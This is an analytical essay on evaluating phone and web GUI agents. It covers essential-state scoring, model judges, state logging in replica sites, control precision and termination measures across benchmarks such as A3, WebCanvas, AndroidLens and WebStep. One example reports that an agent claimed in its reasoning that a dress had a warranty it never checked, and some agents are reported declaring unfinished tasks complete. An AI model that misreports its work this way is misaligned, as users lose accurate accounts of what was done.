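Every model that completed any tasks did worse on process-related tasks than on state-related ones. Yang and colleagues think this shows that agents struggle to keep track of the process, but the process-related tasks may just be harder. Finding the highest-rated restaurant and then opening its menu takes more steps than reading a setting, yet both have a limit of 15 steps. The researchers didn't match the two sets of tasks by length or app.

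The samples are also small. Gemini's gap is 17.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 31. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's gap is 13 points, with an interval from about zero to 26. In the Chinese apps, Qwen's gap is only 2.2 points, with scores of 28.9% on state-related tasks and 26.7% on process-related ones.

Even a large and certain gap would not show that the action record changed any verdicts. To test that, the researchers would have to rerun the judge on the same process-related runs with only the final screenshot and count how many it wrongly passed. They didn't do this, although it would have taken only 68 more model calls per agent.

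The outcome counts set an upper limit on how much scores could rise if the judge had no record of the actions. Under ProBench's rules, such a judge could pass additional runs only if the agent had declared them complete. Gemini wrongly declared completion in 13 runs across both types of task. It failed to complete 49 process-related tasks, so it never declared completion in at least 36 of them, and those would have scored zero with or without a record. If all 13 wrong declarations were on process-related tasks and all looked convincing on the last screen, Gemini's process-related score would rise from 27.9% to 47.1%, and its overall score from 40.1% to 46.1%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because some of those 13 runs must have been state-related or ended on a visibly wrong screen.

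Most of Gemini's failures on process-related tasks came from not finishing, which an evaluator can see without a record of the clicks. The record could matter more for an agent like GUI-R1-3B, which declared most tasks complete whether or not it had done them.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence more directly, using a collection of 931 phone runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. One of its judges receives only the last screen, as a screenshot and a list of its elements. Another receives mainly text, which lists the agent's actions and the elements on each screen along the way. The table compares the two judges for five underlying models, with approximate error counts calculated from the published rates.

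| Judge's model | Accuracy: last screen → actions | Successes missed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4% → 88.2% | 187 → 56 | 32 → 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% → 87.7% | 75 → 57 | 76 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5% → 84.6% | 84 → 43 | 88 → 100 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% → 83.9% | 145 → 32 | 59 → 117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% → 79.0% | 154 → 163 | 47 → 32 |

The judge that read the actions was more accurate with all five models, though only barely with Claude. Most of the improvement came from recognising successes that the last screen didn't show. With three of the models, this judge also passed more failed runs than the judge without the record. The wireless-mouse example would suggest the opposite, since the danger there is that a judge without the record passes too many runs.

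The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the record, because the two judges also use different prompts and the text judge gets a fuller description of each screen than ProBench's phrases provide. The runs also come from six general benchmarks, where tasks with hidden requirements may be rarer than among ProBench's 68 tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a judge should see more than the last screen, but not that the record helps mainly by catching skipped steps.

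ProBench also uses its record only to decide whether a run passed or failed, although the list of actions would often show how far a failed run got.

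## Splitting a task into states that must be reached

A3 measures how far a run got by splitting each task into essential states, which are conditions that any correct attempt must reach at some point. One example task is to open the travel app Booking.com and search for a one-way flight from Beijing to Shanghai on 20 February for two adults. It has seven essential states:

1. The phone is in the Booking.com app.
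2. One-way flight is selected.
3. The departure city is Beijing.
4. The arrival city is Shanghai.
5. The departure date is 20 February.
6. The number of adults is two.
7. Search results are on the screen.

Each item describes the state of the app, so the agent gets credit for setting the destination to Shanghai whether it types the name, picks the city from a list or taps a recent search.

A3 has two versions, each with tasks from 20 apps. The 2025 version has 201 tasks. The version that Chai and colleagues published in Findings of ACL 2026 has 100 tasks and uses A3RM, a small model they fine-tuned to judge the states. Scores from the two versions can't be compared because both the tasks and the judge changed. All A3 scores below come from the 2025 version.

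### Finding the states in a recording

A person writes the list of states, or a language model generates it from the instruction. After the run, a model judge goes through the recording with a sliding window of a few consecutive screens. For each window, it receives the screenshots joined into one image, the interface elements on those screens and the list of states. It outputs the states shown in the window, or "none". If the task asks a question, the judge also checks the agent's answer.

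The evaluator then takes the union of the replies. Let R be the set of required states, and let A be the set of states that the judge found in at least one window. The run succeeds if A = R. The essential state achieved rate, or ESAR, is

ESAR = |A| / |R|.

Suppose an agent fills in the flight search correctly but leaves the number of adults at one. With a window of three screens, the judging might go like this:

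| Screens in the window | New states found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | In the app, one-way, Beijing | 3 |
| 2–4 | Shanghai | 4 |
| 3–5 | 20 February | 5 |
| 4–6 | Search results | 6 |

The run fails because one state is missing, and its ESAR is 6/7, or about 86%. An agent that only opened the app would also fail, with an ESAR of 14%.

### Scores when no agent succeeds

None of the six agents in the 2025 version completed a hard task, so the success rate could not rank them. ESAR could:

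| Agent | Medium: success | Medium: ESAR | Hard: success | Hard: ESAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 15.6% | 40.1% | 0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% | 27.2% | 0% | 29.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 5.2% | 20.3% | 0% | 20.5% |
| AppAgent | 5.2% | 20.5% | 0% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 9.2% | 0% | 8.6% |

An ESAR of 41.8% is about three of the seven flight-search states, so UI-TARS was usually far from finishing. If it reached each state independently with a probability of 41.8%, it would complete a seven-state task about 0.2% of the time. The percentages imply there were only 30 hard tasks, so we would expect no successes at that rate.

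The top three agents in the table scored slightly higher on hard tasks than on medium ones. A3's harder tasks are harder partly because they add states, such as a price filter or a sort. A longer list of equally easy states lowers the chance of reaching all of them without lowering the average share reached. ESAR therefore removes some of the effect of task length, which is useful for comparing agents but hides what makes long tasks difficult.

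Chai and colleagues interpret a higher ESAR as a sign that an agent is better at breaking a complex task into simpler states. The averages can't show this, because an agent could reach the same share of states by following the first few obvious screens and then getting lost. Reporting which states each agent reached would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Coded checks and model judges

The success rates in the table come from model judges. A3's coded checks were stricter, passing 34 of the 201 UI-TARS runs, while the judges passed 44. Chai and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigid conditions in the code.

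They also conclude that the judges were closer to human opinion, but their figures show almost no difference. The code agreed with people slightly more often than the judges did on four of the six agents, equally often on UI-TARS (93.0% of runs) and less often on one, and the gap was never larger than about one run in 201. The two methods seem to have made mistakes at about the same rate but of different kinds, with the code more often failing good runs.

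In a separate test on 50 tasks, single judges were right 80–86% of the time, and Chai and colleagues estimate that voting raises this to more than 92%. Three judges that are each right 83% of the time would reach 92% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Judges that see the same screens may well share some errors, so the real gain could be smaller.

### Who writes the list

Yang and colleagues, who built ProBench, object that A3's accuracy is limited by how well language models can split tasks into states. An incorrect run can pass if the model leaves out a necessary state. For example, if the model omitted "two adults" from the flight search, a search for one adult would get full marks. A correct run can also fail if the model adds an unnecessary state, such as sorting by price in the wireless-mouse task.

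A3 reports no errors in a check of 30 lists generated by GPT-4o, ten for each level of difficulty, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate error rate. If one list in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is close to 10%. For the ten hard tasks alone, where mistakes are presumably most likely, the limit is about 26%. The flight search can't count as evidence because its list appears in the prompt as GPT-4o's example.

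ProBench doesn't avoid the problem, and Yang and colleagues give no error rate for A3's lists. ProBench's judge has to identify which requirements the final screenshot can't show, which takes much the same skill as writing a list of states. The judge does this anew for every run, so nobody can correct its work in advance, whereas a person could review all 201 of A3's lists once.

People also find some tasks hard to split. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method for live websites, with "key nodes" in place of essential states. It started with 780 tasks from an older collection called Mind2Web and removed 96 that no longer worked. It then dropped another 142, about a fifth of the remainder, because the instructions were ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define. The resulting benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, has 542 tasks, but it underrepresents open-ended requests,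 for which a list of states would probably be least reliable.

### Different routes to the same states

A good list of required states leaves the agent free to choose its route. In one WebCanvas task, the agent must find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The three key nodes are opening the page of upcoming films, filtering by adventure and sorting by popularity. The agent can start from the site's home page or a search engine, and it can filter and sort in either order. Mind2Web-Live tasks average 4.5 key nodes, compared with 8.4 steps in the human recordings, so nearly half the steps are not scored separately.

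Code checks most of these nodes by matching a web address, a page element or the text in a field. Where exact matching is too rigid, a language model compares the meaning. Pan and colleagues prefer web addresses because they survive changes to a page's layout better than references to particular buttons. They still had to repair 18 tasks in three months, about 3% of the benchmark. At that rate, around 13% would need repair each year. This is close to the 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks that had stopped working about a year after Mind2Web's release.

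Agents are free to choose their own route only if every key node is truly necessary. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a sample of 40 tasks, and it reached every key node in four of them. When they allowed one missed node, the number of successes rose to ten. Each of the six extra runs had missed only one node, so a single questionable node would have decided whether it passed.

Pan and colleagues also found that for only 46 of the 104 test tasks, reaching the last key node was enough to show that the agent had completed the task. They conclude that checking only the outcome is inadequate on live sites, but the last key node is often a single condition, such as one filter in a web address. A fuller check of the last page might be enough for some of the other 58 tasks.

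### Reached once or still true

A3 takes the union of the states found in each window, so a state still counts if it is later undone. Suppose an agent sets the number of adults to two, and then the page reloads and resets it to one. The agent doesn't notice and runs the search. One window contains the screen with two adults and a later window contains the results, so the judge finds all seven states. The run passes with an ESAR of 100%, although the prices on the screen are for one person.

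The same problem can arise without a reload. An agent could search for one adult, see the results, then open the passenger menu and set two adults without searching again. Every state was true at some point, but the agent never ran the search the user wanted.

To make the difference precise, let h_i(t) be 1 if state i holds at step t and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the last step. An evaluator could use any of three rules:

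- **Ever reached:** for each state i, h_i(t) = 1 at some step t, which can differ from state to state.
- **True together:** there is one step t at which h_i(t) = 1 for every state i.
- **True at the end:** h_i(T) = 1 for every state i.

Any run that passes the third rule also passes the second, and any run that passes the second also passes the first. "Ever reached" is therefore the most lenient of the three. The table applies them to four flight searches:

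| Run | Ever reached | True together | True at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct search, agent stops on the results | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reload resets two adults to one before the search | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Agent sets two adults after the search and doesn't repeat it | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct search, agent then returns to the phone's home screen | Pass | Pass | Fail |

"True together" gives sensible answers here because all seven states should hold when the results appear. (The last run is debatable, since the user may have wanted the results left open.) It would not work for every task. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of comparing car rental prices in two apps, Fliggy and Meituan, and staying on the final page of the cheaper one. The agent has to see both prices, but they never appear on the screen together. An evaluator would need to check that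 the agent reached each price page at some point and that the cheaper offer is still open at the end.

A benchmark's designers could mark whether each state must occur once, last until a later state, or hold at the end. This would add work for whoever writes the list of states and give a language model more chances to make a mistake.

A3 compared its judges' verdicts with people's, which roughly limits how many passes in its own tasks could be false because a required state was reached and later undone. The judges disagreed with people on about 14 of UI-TARS's 201 runs for all reasons combined, so at most about 14 of its 44 passes could be false for this reason. The real number is probably much smaller. The limit doesn't apply to longer tasks, which leave more time for a setting to change after the agent has earned credit for it.

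AndroidLens partly addresses the problem. For each checkpoint, which it calls a milestone, annotators store a reference screenshot, the position and text of the key element, and the state that element should be in. The judge is instructed to accept a mistake that the agent later corrects, as long as the final state is right. Conversely, the judge must fail the milestone if the task is to follow a user whom the account already follows and the agent taps the button, unfollowing them.

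However, the judge receives only about ten steps at a time. If the agent follows the user at step 6 and unfollows them at step 8, the judge has access to both actions. If the agent unfollows them at step 23, the evaluator has already credited the milestone and does not check it again.

### When the order matters

A3's union ignores the order in which the agent reaches the states, which suits a form whose fields can be filled in any order. AndroidLens distinguishes milestones that can be reached in any order from those that can't. An agent can filter by price and brand in either order, so the judge looks for both milestones at once. The agent has to check a schedule before telling someone about it, so the judge looks for the second milestone only after finding the first.

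For ordered milestones, the evaluator sends the judge one segment after another until the judge finds the current milestone, then starts looking for the next one from the following step. As described, this procedure never gets past a milestone that the agent skipped. An agent that completes all but the second of five ordered milestones gets credit for one, while A3's method would give it credit for four.

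The lower score is fair if the later steps depend on the missing one, since telling someone about a schedule is not much use if the agent never looked at it. It seems harsh if the annotators ordered two independent errands only because the person who recorded the task did them in that order. If the judge missed a single milestone that the agent had reached, the effect on the score would be the same as if the agent had skipped it.

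One of AndroidLens's main findings is that average task progress, the mean share of milestones completed per task, fell as tasks got longer. The benchmark has 571 tasks that take people an average of 26 steps, and Cao, Wang and colleagues ran agents live on 110 of them with a limit of 50 steps. They infer that agents usually complete only the early milestones. That may be true, but where milestones are ordered, the evaluator can give credit only for an unbroken run from the start. A score without this ordering rule would show whether agents also completed some of the later milestones. The 50-step limit also leaves less room for mistakes on the longest tasks.

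### Easy states and free credit

Some states take almost no skill to reach. Most A3 instructions name the app, so opening it is nearly automatic, yet it accounts for 14% of the score on a seven-state task. An agent that opened the right app in 60% of seven-state tasks and did nothing else would get an ESAR of about 8.6%, which is what GPT-4o scored on hard tasks.

Some required states may be true before the agent does anything. Flight searches commonly start with one adult selected, so if the user wanted a ticket for one person, an agent would get credit for that state just by opening the search form. Designers can measure this unearned credit by scoring one agent that does nothing and another that only opens the app, then remove the states that both agents reach or give them less weight.

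The way a list divides the task also affects the score. If A3 merged the two cities and the date into one state, the run that forgot the second adult would score 4/5, or 80%, where it now scores 86%. Similar shares on different benchmarks therefore say little about similar ability:

| Benchmark | Best agent | Tasks completed | Share of states reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3, 2025 version | UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 21.9% | 46.5% |
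| WebCanvas | GPT-4 | 23.1% | 48.8% |
| AndroidLens | Mobile-Agent-E | 12.7% | 50.5% |

All three agents reached about half the states, but the lists of states, the tasks and the rules about order differ. The agents also use old models, from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are useful only for showing how the measures behave.

A partial score doesn't always separate agents better than a success rate does. In AndroidLens, five of the eight agents had average progress between 39.1% and 40.8%, although the number of tasks they completed ranged from two to eight out of 110. If progress varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, each agent's average would have a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the 1.7-point spread among those five. Cao, Wang and colleagues describe average progress as more informative than the success rate. It clearly separates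 the best and worst agents but barely distinguishes those in the middle.

### Tasks made of repeated items

The share of states reached is easiest to interpret when the states are all of the same kind. *AndroidLong* tests agents in six phone apps on long tasks that repeat an operation over a list. In one task, the agent had to mark every expense above 200 yuan as "Cleared". A model handled the transactions visible on the screen but stopped without scrolling down, so it completed three of seven subgoals. In another task, the agent had to create four calendar events and set reminders for the morning ones. It spent steps on redundant actions and ran out of turns after completing two of four subgoals.

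Here no subgoal is much easier than the others, so a user who sees "three of seven" knows roughly how much work is left. Four successive versions of AndroidLong's own model tried to make a list of calendar events repeat yearly, and completed zero, five, five and eight of the eight subgoals. With binary success, the first three versions would all have scored zero.

Reaching more subgoals doesn't always mean finishing more tasks:

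| App | Model | Subgoals reached | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | GPT-4.1 | 78% | 37% |
| Clock | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 63% |
| Music player | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 23% |
| Music player | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 32% |

In both apps, the model that reached fewer subgoals completed more tasks. This happens when one agent's failures are concentrated in a few tasks and the other's are spread over many. An agent that finishes five of ten tasks and does nothing in the rest reaches half the subgoals. So does an agent that gets halfway through every task and finishes none. The first is more useful to someone who wants to delegate a whole job, while the second might suit someone who plans to check the work and fill in the gaps anyway.

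In WebCanvas, too, an agent reached more key nodes but completed fewer tasks. On 130 tasks, GPT-4 reached 46.9% of the key nodes and completed 16.9% of the tasks. Pan and colleagues then added a second model, which reviewed the agent's progress against human-written key nodes. With this addition, the agent reached 52.3% of the key nodes, but its success rate fell to 12.3%. The drop is only six tasks and may be chance. The second model also decided when a task was complete, so it may have ended some runs too early.

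Like a final-state check, a list of required states can miss side effects. For example, an agent that marked every transaction as "Cleared", including the small ones, would still have made all seven required changes.

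## Logging every state change inside the test environment

A3's model judges have to recognise each state in a screenshot. An evaluator who builds the software can skip that step, because the software can log every change as it happens. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with ten websites modelled on real ones, including a mail service, a shop and a site for booking accommodation. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks, 180 on each site. The agent uses the web page while the site keeps a log that the agent never sees.

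### States, actions and transitions

Each site runs on a Markov decision process, the kind of model that GUI-Libra uses to describe an agent's run. Here it has four parts:

- S is the set of states. A state holds the agent's position on the site (the open page, search terms and filters) and the facts about items that the site has revealed so far.
- A is the set of actions, such as searching, opening a product or placing an order.
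- T is the transition function, which gives the next state: s_t+1 = T(s_t, a_t).
- ρ₀ is the starting set-up, meaning the task and the items on the site.

A single logged action can cover several clicks and keystrokes. If the agent clicks on the search box, types a word and presses enter, the site logs one search. Each click goes to the model, which computes the next state, and the page changes only when the site redraws it from that state. The log and the page therefore match on everything that matters to the task, unless the code has a bug.

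In one shopping task, the agent must search for fiction in the books department, find the book whose material is leather and add it to the cart. Fara-7B, a small model from Microsoft, failed after eight actions:

| Fara's action | Change that the site logged | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for "Books" | Results for "Books" | Not much, since the task said "fiction" |
| Sets the department to Books | Filter applied | Yes, it narrowed the list |
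| Opens a book and goes back | Details of product 9 revealed | Only by giving evidence against a wrong book |
| Opens another and goes back | Details of product 27 revealed | Only by giving evidence against a wrong book |
| Opens a third | Details of product 36 revealed | Only by giving evidence against a wrong book |
| Adds it to the cart | Product 36 in the cart | No, the right book was product 39 |

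WebStep doesn't label individual steps as progress, so the last column is an interpretation, though an easy one here because the designers know which book is right. The log shows that Fara never opened the right book, while a final-state check would show only that the cart held the wrong one.

### What WebStep measures

Chung and colleagues calculate several measures from the log. Let e* be the target item, and let v_k be the last item whose page the agent opened before it first attempted the final action, such as placing an order.

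- Exploration success is the share of runs in which v_k = e*, meaning that the agent had found the right item.
- Execution success is the share of those runs that went on to pass.
- Coverage is the share of the task's relevant facts that the site had revealed by step t. If C is the set of facts and C_t the part revealed so far, coverage is |C_t| / |C|. The published scores use the step at which the agent takes the final action.
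- The step ratio is the number of interface actions per logged transition.

| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude CUA (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
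| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The three small models have success rates within three points of each other, but they fail differently. UI-TARS found the right item 5.9 points more often than GUI-Owl, but then more often failed to finish the task. With 1,800 tasks, the difference in finding items is too large to be chance. The difference in finishing is harder to interpret because it compares the agents on different tasks. UI-TARS may have found the right item in some tasks that were harder to finish.

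Success rates for each site show some of the differences that the average hides, without any process data. Fara passed 37.8% of the shopping tasks and 50.0% of the mail tasks, while UI-TARS passed 16.7% and 71.1%.

The accommodation site is a better example of why the log is useful. All three small models found the right listing about half the time, but Fara passed 31.1% of the tasks, GUI-Owl 11.7% and UI-TARS 8.9%. A developer who saw only the success rates might try to improve how UI-TARS searches, even though most of the difference between the models arose after they had found the listing.

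Even so, Fara's lead there depends on a lenient rule. WebStep passes a run if the agent reached the right item with enough information to act but never took the final action. Chung and colleagues added this "safe pass" partly because Fara's developers trained it to stop before entering payment details. Only 6% of Fara's accommodation runs ended with the required final action, usually a booking, compared with 15% of GUI-Owl's. GUI-Owl would probably have led if only finished bookings counted. It is also unclear when the rule applies, since one published example counts a missed click on a "Star" button as a failure.

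### Where runs went wrong

Chung and colleagues locate errors by comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task. They find the last state that both runs visited and look at what each agent did next.

| Type of split | What happened | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch | The next actions differed, and neither was the final one | The failing agent most often opened an item's page (33–79% of cases, depending on the agent). GUI-Owl applied a filter in 31%. |
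| Delayed finish | The successful agent finished, and the other carried on | GUI-Owl and Fara spent 48% of their extra actions moving between pages. OpenAI's agent spent 64% opening items. |
| Premature finish | The failing agent finished, and the other carried on | Opening items and moving between pages were the steps most often skipped. Searches made up 10–16% of skipped steps for the small models and 1–3% for the two strongest agents. |

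In one task that UI-TARS finished prematurely, it had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the first dress in the results and added it to the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, but wrote in its reasoning that the dress had one.

These results identify the kind of step at which two runs diverge, but that step isn't always the mistake that made the run fail. Fara diverged at its first search for the leather book, but it could have recovered at any point before adding the wrong one to the cart. The method also needs a successful run for comparison, so it can't diagnose tasks that every agent fails.

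The log is also a limited record of what an agent knew. It records which facts the site made available, but an agent may open a page and overlook the line that matters. High coverage is therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than it may appear.

### The reference solution as a yardstick

Chung and colleagues also write an "oracle trajectory" for each task, which they describe as the shortest valid solution. They sort its actions into five skills: searching, filtering, inspecting items, navigating and taking the final action. A skill's invocation rate is the share of runs in which the agent used it, counting only tasks whose oracle trajectory includes it.

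On the question-and-answer site, Claude's agent had a navigation rate 30 points higher than OpenAI's and an inspection rate 6.7 points lower. Chung and colleagues conclude that Claude's agent is better at navigation and needs training in inspection. But the two agents passed almost the same share of tasks, 77.8% for Claude's and 79.4% for OpenAI's, so OpenAI's agent may not have needed to navigate as much. Results from the shopping site are a stronger reason to doubt the conclusion. Claude's agent used filters in 21% of the tasks whose reference solution did and passed 82.8% of all shopping tasks, while GUI-Owl used filters in 85% and passed 12.8%.

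For example, in one mail task the agent must star the email from Priya Patel that mentions "ProjectAlpha006". The reference solution takes seven actions to search for her name, open and close two wrong emails, and open and star the right one. UI-TARS took two actions to search for "ProjectAlpha006" and star the result, then opened the folder of starred emails.

The shortcut was sound, and the coverage rules give credit for this kind of search. But UI-TARS would get a lower invocation rate because it did not open an email. The rate would also include no final action, because that action has to end the run and UI-TARS looked in the folder afterwards. The unnecessary visit to the folder would count as navigation.

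The reference solution for the leather book has the opposite problem. It opens the right book first, which an agent could do only by luck unless it already knew the answer. Even if the site's log is exact, someone still has to define a good run.

### Controlling the difficulty

WebStep fills each site with items generated for the task, exactly one of which meets every requirement. It can also add "hard negatives", which look the same as the target in a list but differ in a detail on their own pages. For example, two products might have the same title, price and category but different sellers.

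Difficulty also depends on the length of the reference solution and on where the agent can find the necessary facts. Some tasks need only the list, others need a search or filter, and the hardest require opening individual items. The table gives exploration success:

| Agent | 1 hard negative | 3 hard negatives | List is enough | Must open items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude CUA | 98.7% | 89.8% | 95.1% | 88.3% |
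| OpenAI CUA | 93.6% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 51.4% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 37.3% | 61.7% | 44.2% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 32.8% | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 35.2% |

An agent that always reached the right list and then guessed would pick the target 50% of the time with one hard negative and 25% with three. Fara's rate also roughly halves, although its rate with one hard negative is too high for pure guessing.

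The gap between agents is already large on easy tasks and widens on harder ones, although Chung and colleagues conclude that agents perform similarly on the easy tasks. Claude's agent leads Fara by 36.5 points on tasks that need only the list and by 49.4 points on tasks that require opening items.

The length of the reference solution is a weaker predictor of difficulty. Fara found the target in 42.6% of tasks with a one-step solution and 40.8% of those with a ten-step solution.

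The comparison between tasks with different numbers of hard negatives could also be better controlled. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 78 tasks with one hard negative, and tasks with more hard negatives may differ in other ways. Since the designers generate the items, they could run the same task with one, two and three hard negatives to measure the effect directly.

### Setting a control to an exact value

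A log of state changes records little when a click misses its target. In one WebStep run, Fara found the right answer on the question-and-answer site and tried to upvote it, but clicked on a block of code instead. The click changed nothing, so only the raw record of clicks shows how close Fara came to upvoting the answer.

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of precision separately, using 2,209 screenshots from desktops, websites and phones that cover 23 types of control. In one example, the agent must move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. Clicking anywhere on the slider would show that the agent had found it, but only a region about 2% of the screen's width sets the right value.

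The agent gives two points for each screenshot: p⁰ to locate the control and p¹ to set it. Annotators draw a box L around the whole control and a smaller box K around the part that sets the value. They do this for the current layout (L⁰ and K⁰) and for the layout after the change (L¹ and K¹). Each measure is the share of screenshots that meet a condition:

- Localization success (SR@Loc): p⁰ is in L⁰.
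- Interaction success (SR@Int): p¹ is in K⁰.
- Exact state at the control (ES-SR@Loc): p⁰ is in L¹, and the recorded state equals the goal.
- Exact state at the interaction point (ES-SR@Int): p¹ is in K¹, and the recorded state equals the goal.

Ji and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. These are the averages for five of them:

| Model | SR@Loc | SR@Int | ES-SR@Loc | ES-SR@Int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
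| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 22.8% | 36.6% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 5.6% | 7.9% | 5.6% |

The models often found the right control but missed the part that would set it correctly. When Ji and colleagues gave Gemini a box suggested by another model, its ES-SR@Int rose by 14.9 points on average. Giving it only a description of the control barely helped, which suggests that the main difficulty was pointing accurately.

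SR@Int and ES-SR@Int are identical for all five models. Ji and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an agent that clicks the right spot usually reaches the right state. But the test runs no software, so the state after a click comes from the annotations, and the exact-state score in practice measures whether the agent hits a small target.

Those targets are also uncertain. When two annotators independently drew the smaller box, their boxes had a median overlap of 68%. They agreed on 88.5% of numeric goal states.

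The breakdown by type of control also needs caution. UGround located 82.1% of sliders but never hit the part that would set them, while it located 96.7% of plus-and-minus buttons and hit the correct part for 80.0%. However, all eight models in the breakdown score zero on seven types of control, including date pickers and dropdown menus, even for locating them. The slider percentages fit a sample of 95 sliders, but the benchmark has 291, so the breakdown may cover a subset that lacks those seven types.

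An instrumented app could read the slider's value after the agent lets go, so it wouldn't need the boxes. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple apps that expose their full state at every step. A task passes only if the whole state matches the target, so an extra purchase or message would fail it. *MobileGym* (2026) compares a simulated phone's state before and after a run and reports any change outside the expected outcome as a side effect. That would catch the agent that marks every expense as "Cleared", including the small ones.

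### Replicas and live apps

Logging state changes in code needs no model judge and no annotation of individual runs, but it works only for software that the evaluator can build or modify. OSWorld 2.0 likewise hosts its own copies of some online services. For most commercial apps, the alternative to a replica is the live version. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports problems with two live benchmarks: bot detection blocked about 38% of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and website changes had made 22% of tasks in WebVoyager out of date.

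Replicas take a lot of work, even with AI writing most of the code. *WebHarbor* has 153 of them, which 57 contributors built in about five months. Each replica went through two or three rounds of human review, and each round took one to two hours, so reviewing all of them took roughly 300 to 900 hours. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. These replicas support checks of the final result, but a detailed log like WebStep's would need further work.

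*AutoWebWorld* (2026) automates more of the process. It generates a site from a finite state machine (a list of states and the permitted moves between them) and keeps only the trajectories that a program can replay to the goal. The replay confirms that the recorded solutions work, but not that the site behaves like a real one.

Checking code can also be wrong. On *WebHarbor*'s 306 test tasks, the code passed 86.7% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, while a model judge passed 95.4%. The two disagreed on about one run in ten, so at least one of them was wrong on each of those runs.

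Agents tend to score higher on replicas of websites than on the live sites. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points more on *WebHarbor*'s copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the originals. They ranked in the same order on both, but the gaps between them changed. Orchard-4B led GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites and by only 3.8 on the copies. Replicas might therefore be good enough for ranking agents, but they are less reliable for measuring how much better one agent is than another.

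Scores are higher partly because designers leave things out. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) copies 17 commercial phone apps without their advertisements, personal recommendations, network delays or many of the pages that the tasks don't need. Removing pages also removes wrong turns, although Feng and colleagues estimate that this accounts for at most 4.28% of measured success. The copies look fairly convincing. People comparing real and simulated screenshots couldn't decide which was real 46.3% of the time, but when they did choose, they were right 81% of the time.

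Interruptions may affect agents more than changes in appearance do. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added pop-ups, promotions, delays, incoming calls and other disturbances to copies of websites and phone apps. All seven agents completed fewer tasks, with relative losses from 13.8% to 78.6%. The phone agents Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each completed 40.0% of tasks on undisturbed screens, but 25.7% and 8.6% with the disturbances. That difference is only six of the 35 phone tasks, but no one could have predicted it from the agents' equal scores on undisturbed screens.

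Wu and colleagues' experiment also shows that designers can deliberately add pop-ups to a replica and, unlike on a live site, show every agent the same ones. They can vary its appearance and content too. When Ullrich and colleagues did this with their apps, including some deliberately misleading text, Kimi-VL-3B's average success on simple tasks ranged from 4% to 63%, a spread they would have missed with one fixed design.

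## When agents stop and how many steps they waste

An agent usually decides for itself when a task is finished, and it can be wrong in either direction. It may declare success on a task it hasn't done, or carry on after doing everything the user asked. SPA-Bench, which Chen and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025, measures both mistakes. It has 300 tasks within a single app and 40 that involve two or three apps, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers ran 11 agents, all from 2024 or earlier, and recorded seven measures:

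- **Success:** whether the agent did the task.
- **Step ratio:** the agent's steps divided by a person's, for successful runs only.
- **Termination reason:** whether the agent declared the task complete, reached the step limit or hit an error.
- **Premature termination:** the agent declared the task complete, but the run was a failure.
- **Overdue termination:** the agent reached the step limit, but the run was a success.
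- **Time:** how long the run took.
- **API cost:** what the calls to a commercial model cost.

The step limit is twice the number of steps a person needed. The step ratio and both termination measures depend on the success verdict, so any mistake in that verdict affects them too.

### How SPA-Bench detects success

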